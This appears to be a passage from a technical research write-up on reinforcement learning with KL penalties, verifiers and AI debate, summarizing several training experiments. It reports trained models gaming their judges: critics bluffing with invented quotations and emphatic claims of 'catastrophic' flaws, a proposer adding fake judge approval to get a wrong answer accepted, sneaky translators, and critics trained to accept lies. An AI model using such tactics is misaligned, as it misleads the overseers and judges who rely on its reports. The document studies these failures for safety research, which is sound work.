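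The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds and reset the translator and verifier to their initial weights each round. The results on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
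| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit, because the prover in that game had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its low accuracy. Their version of the game also differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and prompts, and it stopped in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up.

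Kim and Lee used β = 0.001 for both the solver and the translator. With rewards of 0 and 1, this penalty hardly restricts the solver, because the exact target would almost always be correct on any problem the initial model sometimes solves. The solver reached only 57%, so its limits came mainly from the training and the network. Kim and Lee also trained only a small set of added weights (a rank-1 LoRA), which may have done more than the penalty to keep the models close to their starting point.

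β is harder to interpret for the translator because Kim and Lee rescaled the verifier's scores within each group of four samples to have the same spread. A tiny difference in the original scores can then produce as large a reward gap as a big difference, so the same β no longer corresponds to a fixed trade-off between the verifier's score and KL divergence.

A translator also can't repair a wrong answer. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those a faithful translator has to present the wrong answer as clearly as it can, so safety depends on the verifier rejecting it. A clear translation doesn't show how the solver actually reached its answer either.

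Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they published examples. One problem says that a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and asks for the total. The untrained translator calculated 126 for the second day and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote a much shorter solution, which calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator from the same round calculated 126 and gave that as its answer. The two solutions contain the same steps, so a reader has to do the missing addition to know which one is right.

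## Train debaters and see what the optimization finds

Debaters are rewarded according to the judge's verdict rather than an answer key, so training can reinforce any tactic that sways the judge. Two groups trained debaters by reinforcement learning in 2026. In both experiments, the proposer's answers improved, and the critic learned to browbeat the judge when the rules allowed it. Neither group reported a KL penalty or a KL divergence, so explaining these results as conditioning is partly conjecture.

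### An earlier run with a known penalty

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an experiment that did include a KL penalty in its loss function. Two debaters defended opposite answers to questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages they quoted. The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, first trained on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original version agreed 72% of the time with an advocate who had no opponent.

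The debaters trained with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. For speeches y₁ and y₂, let the rewards r₁ and r₂ be the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's side. The main part of the loss is lowest when

β · [ ln( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − ln( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) ] = γ · (r₁ − r₂)

Dividing by β shows that the target policy is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(γ · r(y)/β), which is also the target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with coefficient β/γ. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 7, so the effective coefficient was about 0.07. If a speech leaves the judge 10 points more confident than its rival does, training should multiply its probability relative to its rival's by about four. The trained policy can differ from this target because the loss covers only the sampled pairs and includes a small extra term favouring the better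 speech. Both rounds of training started from the same fine-tuned model, so their updates did not compound.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, up from 31% before DPO. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward debaters for making the judge accurate. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a lone consultant in the same way, the judge's accuracy did not improve.

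The trained debaters quoted 96% more text from the story, while the consultants mostly repeated the quotations they had already used. The debaters' skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. Their win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of the training judge.

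Refutation seems to have contributed little. Across all checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. Quoting more of the story also helps a judge who can't read it, but that benefit may not carry over to mathematics, where the judge already has the whole problem.

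### Better proposals and a worse judge

One of the 2026 experiments dropped the hidden text and let the proposer choose its own answer. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition questions. In the short form of the debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic attacked it. The long form added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. For comparison, the researchers trained a lone proposer against the judge and another against the answer key. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and 100 steps cost about $250.

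Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate reached an accuracy between those of the lone-proposer and answer-key methods. With Qwen as the judge, the four methods were hard to tell apart, because Qwen could already recognise correct solutions almost perfectly. These results come from a single random seed.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps of the long debate, mainly because it started rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to use strong, emotive language to call every solution inadequate. In the long debate, it often began by agreeing with the proposer, then declared the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same pattern developed more slowly with the Qwen judge.

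Proposals kept improving even though the judge rejected so many good ones. This is possible because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts at a question, so only differences between attempts matter. Suppose correct solutions win 10% of the time and wrong ones 2%. Training still favours correct solutions, but only weakly. In a KL-penalized run with β = 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of a correct solution by 2.2, compared with about 400 if correct solutions won 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%. A critic that wins nearly every time therefore doesn't have to reverse the proposer's progress, but it leaves only small reward differences to drive it.

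Kenton and colleagues point out that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit.

### A judge that holds up

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Their policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems in the validation set. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

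| Training method | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone proposer, judge's reward | 3 | 72.6% | Declined steadily |
| Debate, judge's reward | 4 | 74.7% | Stable for much longer |
| Lone proposer, answer key | 1 | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the lone proposer and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs also mixed three word limits and two critic prompts.

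After the peak, the lone proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key can't see the peak and so can't stop there. Two simpler remedies did worse than the ordinary lone proposer. When the judge picked the better of two solutions, the policy exploited the judge sooner. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

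Reporting KL divergence could remove one weakness in the comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate policy may have moved much less from its starting point than the lone proposer had, which could explain some of debate's stability. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of overoptimization by plotting quality against KL divergence.

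Some evidence suggests that the debaters had settled. Kenton and colleagues played proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in the run. Critics improved consistently only for about the first 25% of training, and proposers for about the first 40%, with no clear cycling between strategies. Slower movement also doesn't easily explain the higher peak, although a lower learning rate alone can sometimes raise it.

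### What the players learned to write

The lone proposer learned to include comments in its solutions that approved the answer, written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its responses did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's own written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one late example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds nine letters to it during the day. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Letter 9 may have been typed already, or it may be typed at any point among the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and summing over all subsets of those seven gives 704. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and before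 any other letter is typed, which gives one order per subset, or 2⁷ = 128. It followed this wrong answer with an invented exchange in which an opponent could find no flaws and a judge called the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

The prompt may have made this tactic easier to find. It described a judge, an opponent named Bob and a reward for winning, so the proposer was probably more likely from the start to comment on all three than it would be in ordinary mathematical writing.

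Under debate, the proposer didn't develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic changed more. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, and by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a number had to be real, which sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority. In one debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed the proposer had contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero, but the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

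Kenton and colleagues worry relatively little about a dishonest critic, because they would keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, but admit that their critics fell short of that ideal. Alongside real objections, the critics used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that a solution had a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

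### Word limits restrict the strategies directly

In preliminary runs without a limit on the critique, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models leads to a hacked judge by default, unless the rules restrict the players.

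To fix this, they limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to the number of words over it. Its private reasoning was not limited. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

In a KL-penalized run, this kind of word penalty acts like a change to the prior. If the critic loses λ for each of e excess words, the target distribution is

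π₀(z) · exp( −λ · e(z)/β ) · exp( r(z)/β ), up to rescaling

where z is the critique and r(z) is the share of votes it wins. The first two factors together form a new reference policy that seldom writes long critiques. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, for instance, going 50 words over the limit divides a critique's odds by about 150. The KL penalty alone gives no such protection, since a language model often writes at length.

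A short critique can still be decisive. In the cubic equation example, the critic had a limit of 100 words and showed why the proposer's minimum was unattainable. But a tight limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error in a long argument, and the judge may then miss the error. The Qwen experiment also limited each turn, to 768 tokens (roughly 550 words), which was evidently too high to stop the spurious attacks.

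Extra room might not be enough, either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct, which is the skill that Elasky and colleagues found a critic needs. But it improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge tended to keep its initial verdict.

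### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

To see whether debate could make up for a poor judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems on its own. A lone proposer exploited this judge fastest. Adding a critic slowed the exploitation, and following the critic with a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy nearly matched that of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

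The arguments got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. In the rebuttal, the proposer used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

The order of turns may matter. Kenton and colleagues gave the proposer the last word in their longer debate, whereas in the Qwen experiment the critic spoke last and learned to save its attack for its final turn. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect, but a trainer could easily test it by swapping the order.

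### What conditioning can explain

Kenton and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning algorithm only as proprietary. The published account of the Qwen experiment describes a standard policy-gradient method and mentions no KL penalty. Without the size of the penalty or the final KL divergence, we can't calculate either target distribution, so we can only ask which of the changes a KL penalty would have allowed.

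Emphatic critiques would have been easy to reach. Suppose 5% of the initial model's critiques are emphatic. Making all of them emphatic requires a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which is a penalty of 0.3 at β = 0.1. If emphasis raises the share of votes won by 0.3, about half the critiques in the target distribution are emphatic. A one-in-a-billion nonsense string would be out of reach at that β. This fits the results, since both groups saw tactics common in human argument and neither reported meaningless strings. But training without the penalty would probably give the same result, because it would almost never sample such a string.

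The disappearance of concessions is more informative about the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the initial critic concedes 70% of the time when the solution is correct, and quibbling wins a share of the votes only 0.05 higher than conceding does. At β = 0.1, a critic matching the target distribution would still concede 59% of the time. For concessions to fall below 2%, β would have to be about 0.01. If these invented figures are roughly right, the penalty was very weak or absent.

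Impersonating the judge is harder to explain as conditioning. On a problem where 60% of the initial model's solutions already win every vote, no behaviour can become more than 1.7 times as common in the target distribution, so impersonation would have to start at 54% or more to reach 90%. Ordinary correct solutions may instead have often lost a vote or two, in which case a very small β would greatly favour any tactic that secured those votes. Or the network may have moved away from the target distribution. A few hundred samples from the initial model, under the same prompt, would show how common impersonation was before training.

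A KL penalty also doesn't guarantee a good result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a small version of prover-estimator debate on QuALITY. Their prover and estimator both started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and they penalized the prover's KL divergence from it. The estimator learned to predict which subclaims a stronger model would accept as true, but the players still ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or settling into uninformative play. The model was small and the prover received at most 20 updates, so the result is only weak evidence about the protocol at larger scale.

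### How much the starting point matters

The researchers who trained the Qwen debaters distinguish between a debate's initialization and its dynamics. The initialization is the starting weights and the debaters' prompts. The dynamics come mainly from the order of turns, the information each player sees and the criteria the judge applies. The researchers expect the dynamics to determine which equilibria are possible, and the initialization to influence which one a run reaches. They suspect that the effect of the initialization may disappear with enough training. They therefore attribute the spurious attacks to the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. Possible fixes include penalizing the critic when the proposer exposes a false objection and having both players submit their final statements simultaneously.

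But with a KL penalty, the reference policy keeps influencing the result however long training lasts. The penalized game has only one equilibrium, so the optimizer's starting point shouldn't affect the ideal result. The starting model still matters because trainers normally use it as the reference policy too.

Kenton and colleagues varied the initial prompts in two ways. In most runs, they told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. In another, they told it to make the strongest case against the proposer. Both critics learned the same adversarial behaviour. They also told some proposers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak as with the normal prompt. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer took about 20% of the training steps to start ignoring this instruction, and only then began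 to exploit the judge.

Training can produce this result without leaving the conditioned distribution. Suppose a proposer with the dishonest prompt is right 5% of the time, and the judge gives right answers 90% of the votes and wrong ones 30%. At β = 0.1, more than 95% of the target distribution's answers are right. The KL divergence from the reference model is only about 2.7 nats, even if the reference model sees the same dishonest prompt. The judge's strong preference for right answers overrides the proposer's starting distribution.

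A dishonest critic, prompted to defend wrong solutions and attack correct ones, was more persistent. With the weakened judge, it invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. The critic is rewarded whenever a solution is rejected, so training discourages it from defending wrong solutions but not from attacking correct ones. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

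Prompted dishonesty is a fairly mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tried a stronger one by training the bad behavior into the weights. They first trained a critic, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to accept whatever a proposer said about health while remaining a capable critic on other subjects. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, only on multiple-choice questions that the original model could answer correctly by itself. The proposer lied on half of them. A simulated judge always rewarded correct criticism, but when the critic accepted a lie about health, the judge penalized it only with probability c.

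Before reinforcement learning, the critic caught 8% of the lies about health. With a perfect judge (c = 1), it caught about 74% after 6,380 steps, and the rate was still rising. A critic without the bad habit had levelled off near 90% much earlier. The gap between the two critics was larger with weaker judges.

Conditioning predicts part of this pattern. The critic gains c by catching a lie instead of accepting it, so the target distribution multiplies the odds of catching it by exp(c/β). At β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 8%, the target catches more than 99.9% of lies if c = 1, but only 19% if c = 0.1. A weak judge can therefore make c so small that the critic still accepts most lies at the optimum. With the perfect judge, the critic was well short of the optimum, so it was limited by the speed of learning.

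In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues used full debates between Qwen3-30B-A3B models that had first learned to answer every question wrongly. The prompt told the debaters to keep answering wrongly on health questions and normally on everything else. Accuracy on the other questions recovered towards the original model's level. Accuracy on health questions, about 14% of the training data, recovered much more slowly, and longer debates slowed it further. The judges penalized the attempts to answer wrongly, so deception of the judges doesn't explain the slower recovery.

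When health questions made up half the training data, both groups recovered at the same rate. When the debaters trained only on other subjects, they hardly improved on health. The same training carried over to health almost perfectly when the debaters weren't instructed to answer wrongly. So a role prompt can persist in a trained debater simply because training rarely covers the questions where the prompt applies.

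## Check whether the trained model is still a conditioned prior

The reported results of the 2026 debate experiments include no KL divergence, so we don't know how far the trained debaters are from a conditioned version of the starting model. An evaluator with the starting and trained models, the judge and the training prompts can measure the distance by sampling responses from each model, scoring them with the judge, and computing each response's probability under both models.

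### Compare the two models on the same responses

Taking the logarithm of the formula for the target distribution gives

ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = r(y)/β − ln Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so two responses with equal reward must have the same log-ratio. Suppose the judge gives two critiques 0.75 each, but their log-ratios are 2.1 and 9.3. Training has then multiplied the second critique's probability by a factor about 1,300 times as large as the first's, which conditioning on the verdict can't do. In a debate, r(y) is an average over the opponent's replies, so the evaluator has to score each response against several replies from the trained opponent.

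The same test works for kinds of response, such as honest and misleading arguments, if the evaluator compares their odds among equally rewarded responses before and after training, separately for each prompt. For example, suppose the reference policy wins 90% of the time on one prompt, always honestly, and 10% of the time on another, where half of its wins come from a trick. The trick accounts for 5% of all wins. After exact conditioning on winning, the policy always wins on both prompts, and the mix of honest and trick wins on each prompt is unchanged, but the trick now accounts for 25% of all wins. An evaluator who pooled the prompts would wrongly conclude that training had favoured the trick.

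A second measurement is the KL divergence of whole responses, which also gives the distance from the target:

KL(π ‖ π*) = ln Z + KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r]/β

The evaluator can estimate Z by averaging exp(r/β) over reference samples, if some of them win. Suppose the reference policy wins 12% of the time, β is 0.1, and the trained policy wins 98% of the time and is 9 nats from the reference policy. Then ln Z is 7.9, and the trained policy is 7.9 + 9 − 9.8 = 7.1 nats from the target. A policy can win every time while only 2.1 nats from the reference policy, so the verdicts don't explain most of the trained policy's movement.

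Figures for single tokens or steps can hide such a shift. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a trained agent's individual actions stayed plausible under the base model, so it also summed the log-ratios over whole trajectories. The shift can also be uneven. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), trained and base models differed most at the opening tokens.

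The evaluator should also look for winning responses that the reference model almost never produces. A low probability alone means little, because any particular long text is improbable. The log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is more informative. If the judge fully accepts 12% of the reference model's responses, this log-ratio can't exceed 2.1 under the target distribution. The evaluator should first read the responses far above that limit.

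A run with random rewards is a useful control. If the reward doesn't depend on the response, the exact target is the reference policy, so any systematic change comes from the training procedure. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on a broad set of prompts made the model's output more random and degraded its abilities. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards could improve results if the model already tended to answer correctly.

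### A model small enough to check exactly

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) ran the comparison on a model whose possible responses they could all enumerate. Each of the 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and the response is one of the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a transformer with 101,706 parameters. Li and colleagues first trained it to answer some prompts correctly most of the time and others almost never, and to give certain wrong answers occasionally.

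On each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one of those wrong answers. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of verifier errors. They measured the hack share, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. It was 0.128 before training, and exact conditioning would leave it there at any β. Exact conditioning would have raised the pooled share by 0.057, for the reason given above.

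| Training method | Hack share, each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | Hack share, one wrong answer accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Exact gradients, Adam optimizer | 0.025 | 0.160 |
| Exact gradients, plain gradient descent | 0.051 | 1.000 |
| Sampled GRPO | about 0.03 | about 0.79 |

GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. These runs had no KL penalty. The drop to 0.025 is clear, but the rise to 0.160 is within the error between random seeds. The ten seeds ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the hack share rose in all ten seeds, by 0.60 on average.

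The cause is that all prompts share one set of weights. When training makes a wrong answer h more likely on one prompt, it usually becomes more likely on others too. The main part of this effect on h at prompt x is

(1/N) · Σ K(x, x′) · π(h | x′) · [ r(x′, h) − V(x′) ], summed over all N prompts x′

K(x, x′) measures how strongly an update that favours h at x′ also favours it at x. V(x′) is the policy's current pass rate at x′, and r(x′, h) is 1 if the verifier accepts h there and 0 otherwise. Each prompt x′ where the verifier accepts h therefore pushes h up in proportion to 1 − V(x′), and each prompt where it rejects h pushes h down in proportion to V(x′).

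Suppose h is equally likely on all 64 prompts, K is the same for every pair, and h is accepted on 48 of the prompts. At a pass rate of 0.5, the pushes add up to 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = 16, so h becomes more common. At a pass rate of 0.9, they add up to 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6, so h becomes rarer. A trick can therefore become more common early in a run and rarer later, so the choice of checkpoint affects what an evaluator finds.

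To test this explanation, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer then no longer affected the result. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all prompts, the separate copies reduced its share by 0.09 and reached 0.96 accuracy, compared with 0.84 for the shared network. The formula is only a partial account. It correctly predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect for 70% of individual prompts, and the effects it leaves out were about as large.

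### What the penalty restored

When each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, a KL penalty of β = 0.3 returned the hack share to its starting value. But the penalty also lowered true accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, because training without it had been suppressing the wrong answers.

That loss comes partly from the prior's mix and partly from the weaker update. A policy conditioned exactly on acceptance would have an accuracy of 1 − 0.128 = 0.872. At β = 0.3, the target also keeps some rejected answers, and its accuracy, calculated from the base model's training recipe, is about 0.82, which matches the result. The penalized run therefore behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, and this made it less accurate. If all prompts accept the same wrong answer, keeping the prior's mix could be a large improvement over the 0.79 reached by sampled GRPO.

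The same mechanism affects which verifier errors are worth fixing. Li and colleagues started from a model that gave both a shared wrong answer and scattered ones, and compared two patches that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at the larger learning rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 with either patch, so someone monitoring only the reward would have missed the difference.

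These numbers don't transfer to debate, because the responses are two tokens long, the researchers planted the wrong answers, and the direction of the change sometimes depended on the learning rate. But the mechanism requires only shared weights and a judge whose errors recur across prompts. An emphatic tone may sway a judge on almost any problem, while a particular false lemma may work on only one. If the mechanism carries over, training would tend to amplify the tone and suppress the lemma, even if both had won equally often at first. The mechanism might also explain why a lone proposer came to impersonate the judge almost every time, which was hard to explain as conditioning. Li and colleagues propose measuring the effect on a real language model from its gradients on individual prompts, but have not done so.

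Ordinary gradient updates also depart from conditioning for a reason other than sharing. Li and colleagues also show that, for a single prompt, plain policy-gradient updates favour whichever of two equally rewarded responses is already more likely, so the odds shift further toward the response that was more likely under the prior.

### When the code optimizes a different objective

A training program has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Let q be the reference policy's probability for a token divided by the trained policy's. One common estimator, K1, is −ln q. Another, K3, is q − 1 − ln q, which varies less from sample to sample. Both are right on average, but the gradient that training follows can still be wrong.

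In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using each estimator. One subtracts the estimate from the reward as a plain number, and the other adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training on current samples |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
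| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of forward KL at each token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the reported KL penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss, which for single-token responses gives the same optimal policy as a forward-KL penalty. If the judge accepts 12% of the reference policy's responses and β is 0.1, that policy wins about 91% of the time, while the intended target would win more than 99.9% of the time. Both policies keep the reference policy's relative odds between responses with equal reward, so the evaluator would have to compare winning responses with losing ones to detect the difference. The log-ratio of policy probability to reference probability should be 10 nats higher for winning responses than for losing ones, but with K3 in the loss it is only 4.3 nats higher.

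Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss for both models. The average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Large training runs often use samples from a slightly outdated copy of the policy, in which case none of the four versions has the correct gradient. The two stable versions still prevented instability in such runs.

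Training can fail to reach the target even when the gradient is correct. If the penalized objective is still rising when the run stops, the policy hasn't converged. If the objective has levelled off but the measured distance from the target is still large, more steps of the same kind probably won't help, and the problem is likely in the network or the gradient.

### Recipes with little or no penalty

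Many training recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues followed two earlier recipes and removed the penalty from their own runs so that it wouldn't constrain learning. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) also used GRPO without a reference model by default. However, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the penalty as part of most of the methods it covers.

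NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping a small KL penalty. Its ProRL models started from a model that already wrote coherent reasoning, whereas the case for dropping the penalty often concerns base models without such fine-tuning. The penalty helped keep training stable and the outputs varied, but its coefficient was only 0.0001. At that coefficient, a policy 100 nats from the reference policy loses only 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The trainers also replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained whenever progress stalled or results got worse, which loosened the constraint further.

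A small KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety. When Yue and colleagues added one with β = 0.001, the model was about as accurate on a single attempt as a model trained without it, but solved far fewer problems when both were given 128 attempts.

Without a KL penalty, the objective has no unique target, so the formula for the policy's distance from that target no longer applies. The evaluator can still measure how far the policy has moved from the reference and check whether the odds among equally rewarded responses have changed. If those odds are the same as in the reference, the run behaved like conditioning, even though the objective didn't require it.

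### Does training go beyond the starting model's repertoire?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its starting model couldn't. Exact conditioning allows this in practice, since it can make a proof with a one-in-a-billion chance nearly certain if no other output is rewarded and β is small enough. With a reliable checker, though, the target never solves a training problem less often than the reference policy does.

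The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers take a rise in pass@k at large k to mean that the model has gained solutions that were previously out of reach. If training raises only pass@1 and not pass@k at large k, they conclude that it has mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

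Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of their own runs, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

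This measure can count lucky guesses as successes, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also found that the trained model's responses to two competition problems had low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity measures how surprising the average token is, so this check is weaker, because small differences per token add up over a long response. Two 1,000-token responses with perplexities of 1.20 and 1.25 differ in log-probability by about 41 nats.

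*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tracked which questions each model could solve, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both solved another 2,388. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first version of ProRL solved 28% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts per question, it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

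Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them solves it within 1,024 attempts. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 against 48. Further training doesn't necessarily reduce coverage either. When Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same data in two ways, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

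Such losses are evidence against exact conditioning, which would have kept those problems solvable, at least among the training prompts. People often cite them, however, as evidence that reinforcement learning only reweights the base model. In debate, the concern is that a critic might lose rare but valid objections while becoming more reliable at common ones.

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for a puzzle about sorting robots, so that the model couldn't have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of puzzles, the starting model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a reward only for complete solutions also failed. They then rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed for about 100 steps, before switching back to the strict reward. The model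 solved less than 1% of the puzzles for another 450 steps, then improved abruptly until it solved all of them.

This result refutes the claim that training can't take a model beyond what the base model can do in practice, but it doesn't show that the starting probability of success was zero. If all 100 test puzzles had 128 attempts, the average success rate could still have been about one in 4,000. As in the experiments of Clay and colleagues, partial credit made the improvement possible, and it also changed the target.

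Later results also differ by task. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training appeared to fix 29 grade-school problems, all of which the small base model solved within 64 attempts. But these problems were easy, and they counted as unsolved only because the base model's single most likely answer was wrong. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to search for information, and they scored higher than the starting model at every number of attempts, including on questions of a kind the starting model had not solved. Whether those questions count as unsolved also depends on how many attempts the starting model had.

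In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which token choices produce the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

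These few changes add up to a very large shift over a whole response. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 came from the trained model. The base model preferred a different token each time, so it gave each of these a probability of at most one half. Together they put the combined policy at least 170 nats from the base model. Conditioning the base model on success would move it only 2.3 nats on a problem it solves 10% of the time.

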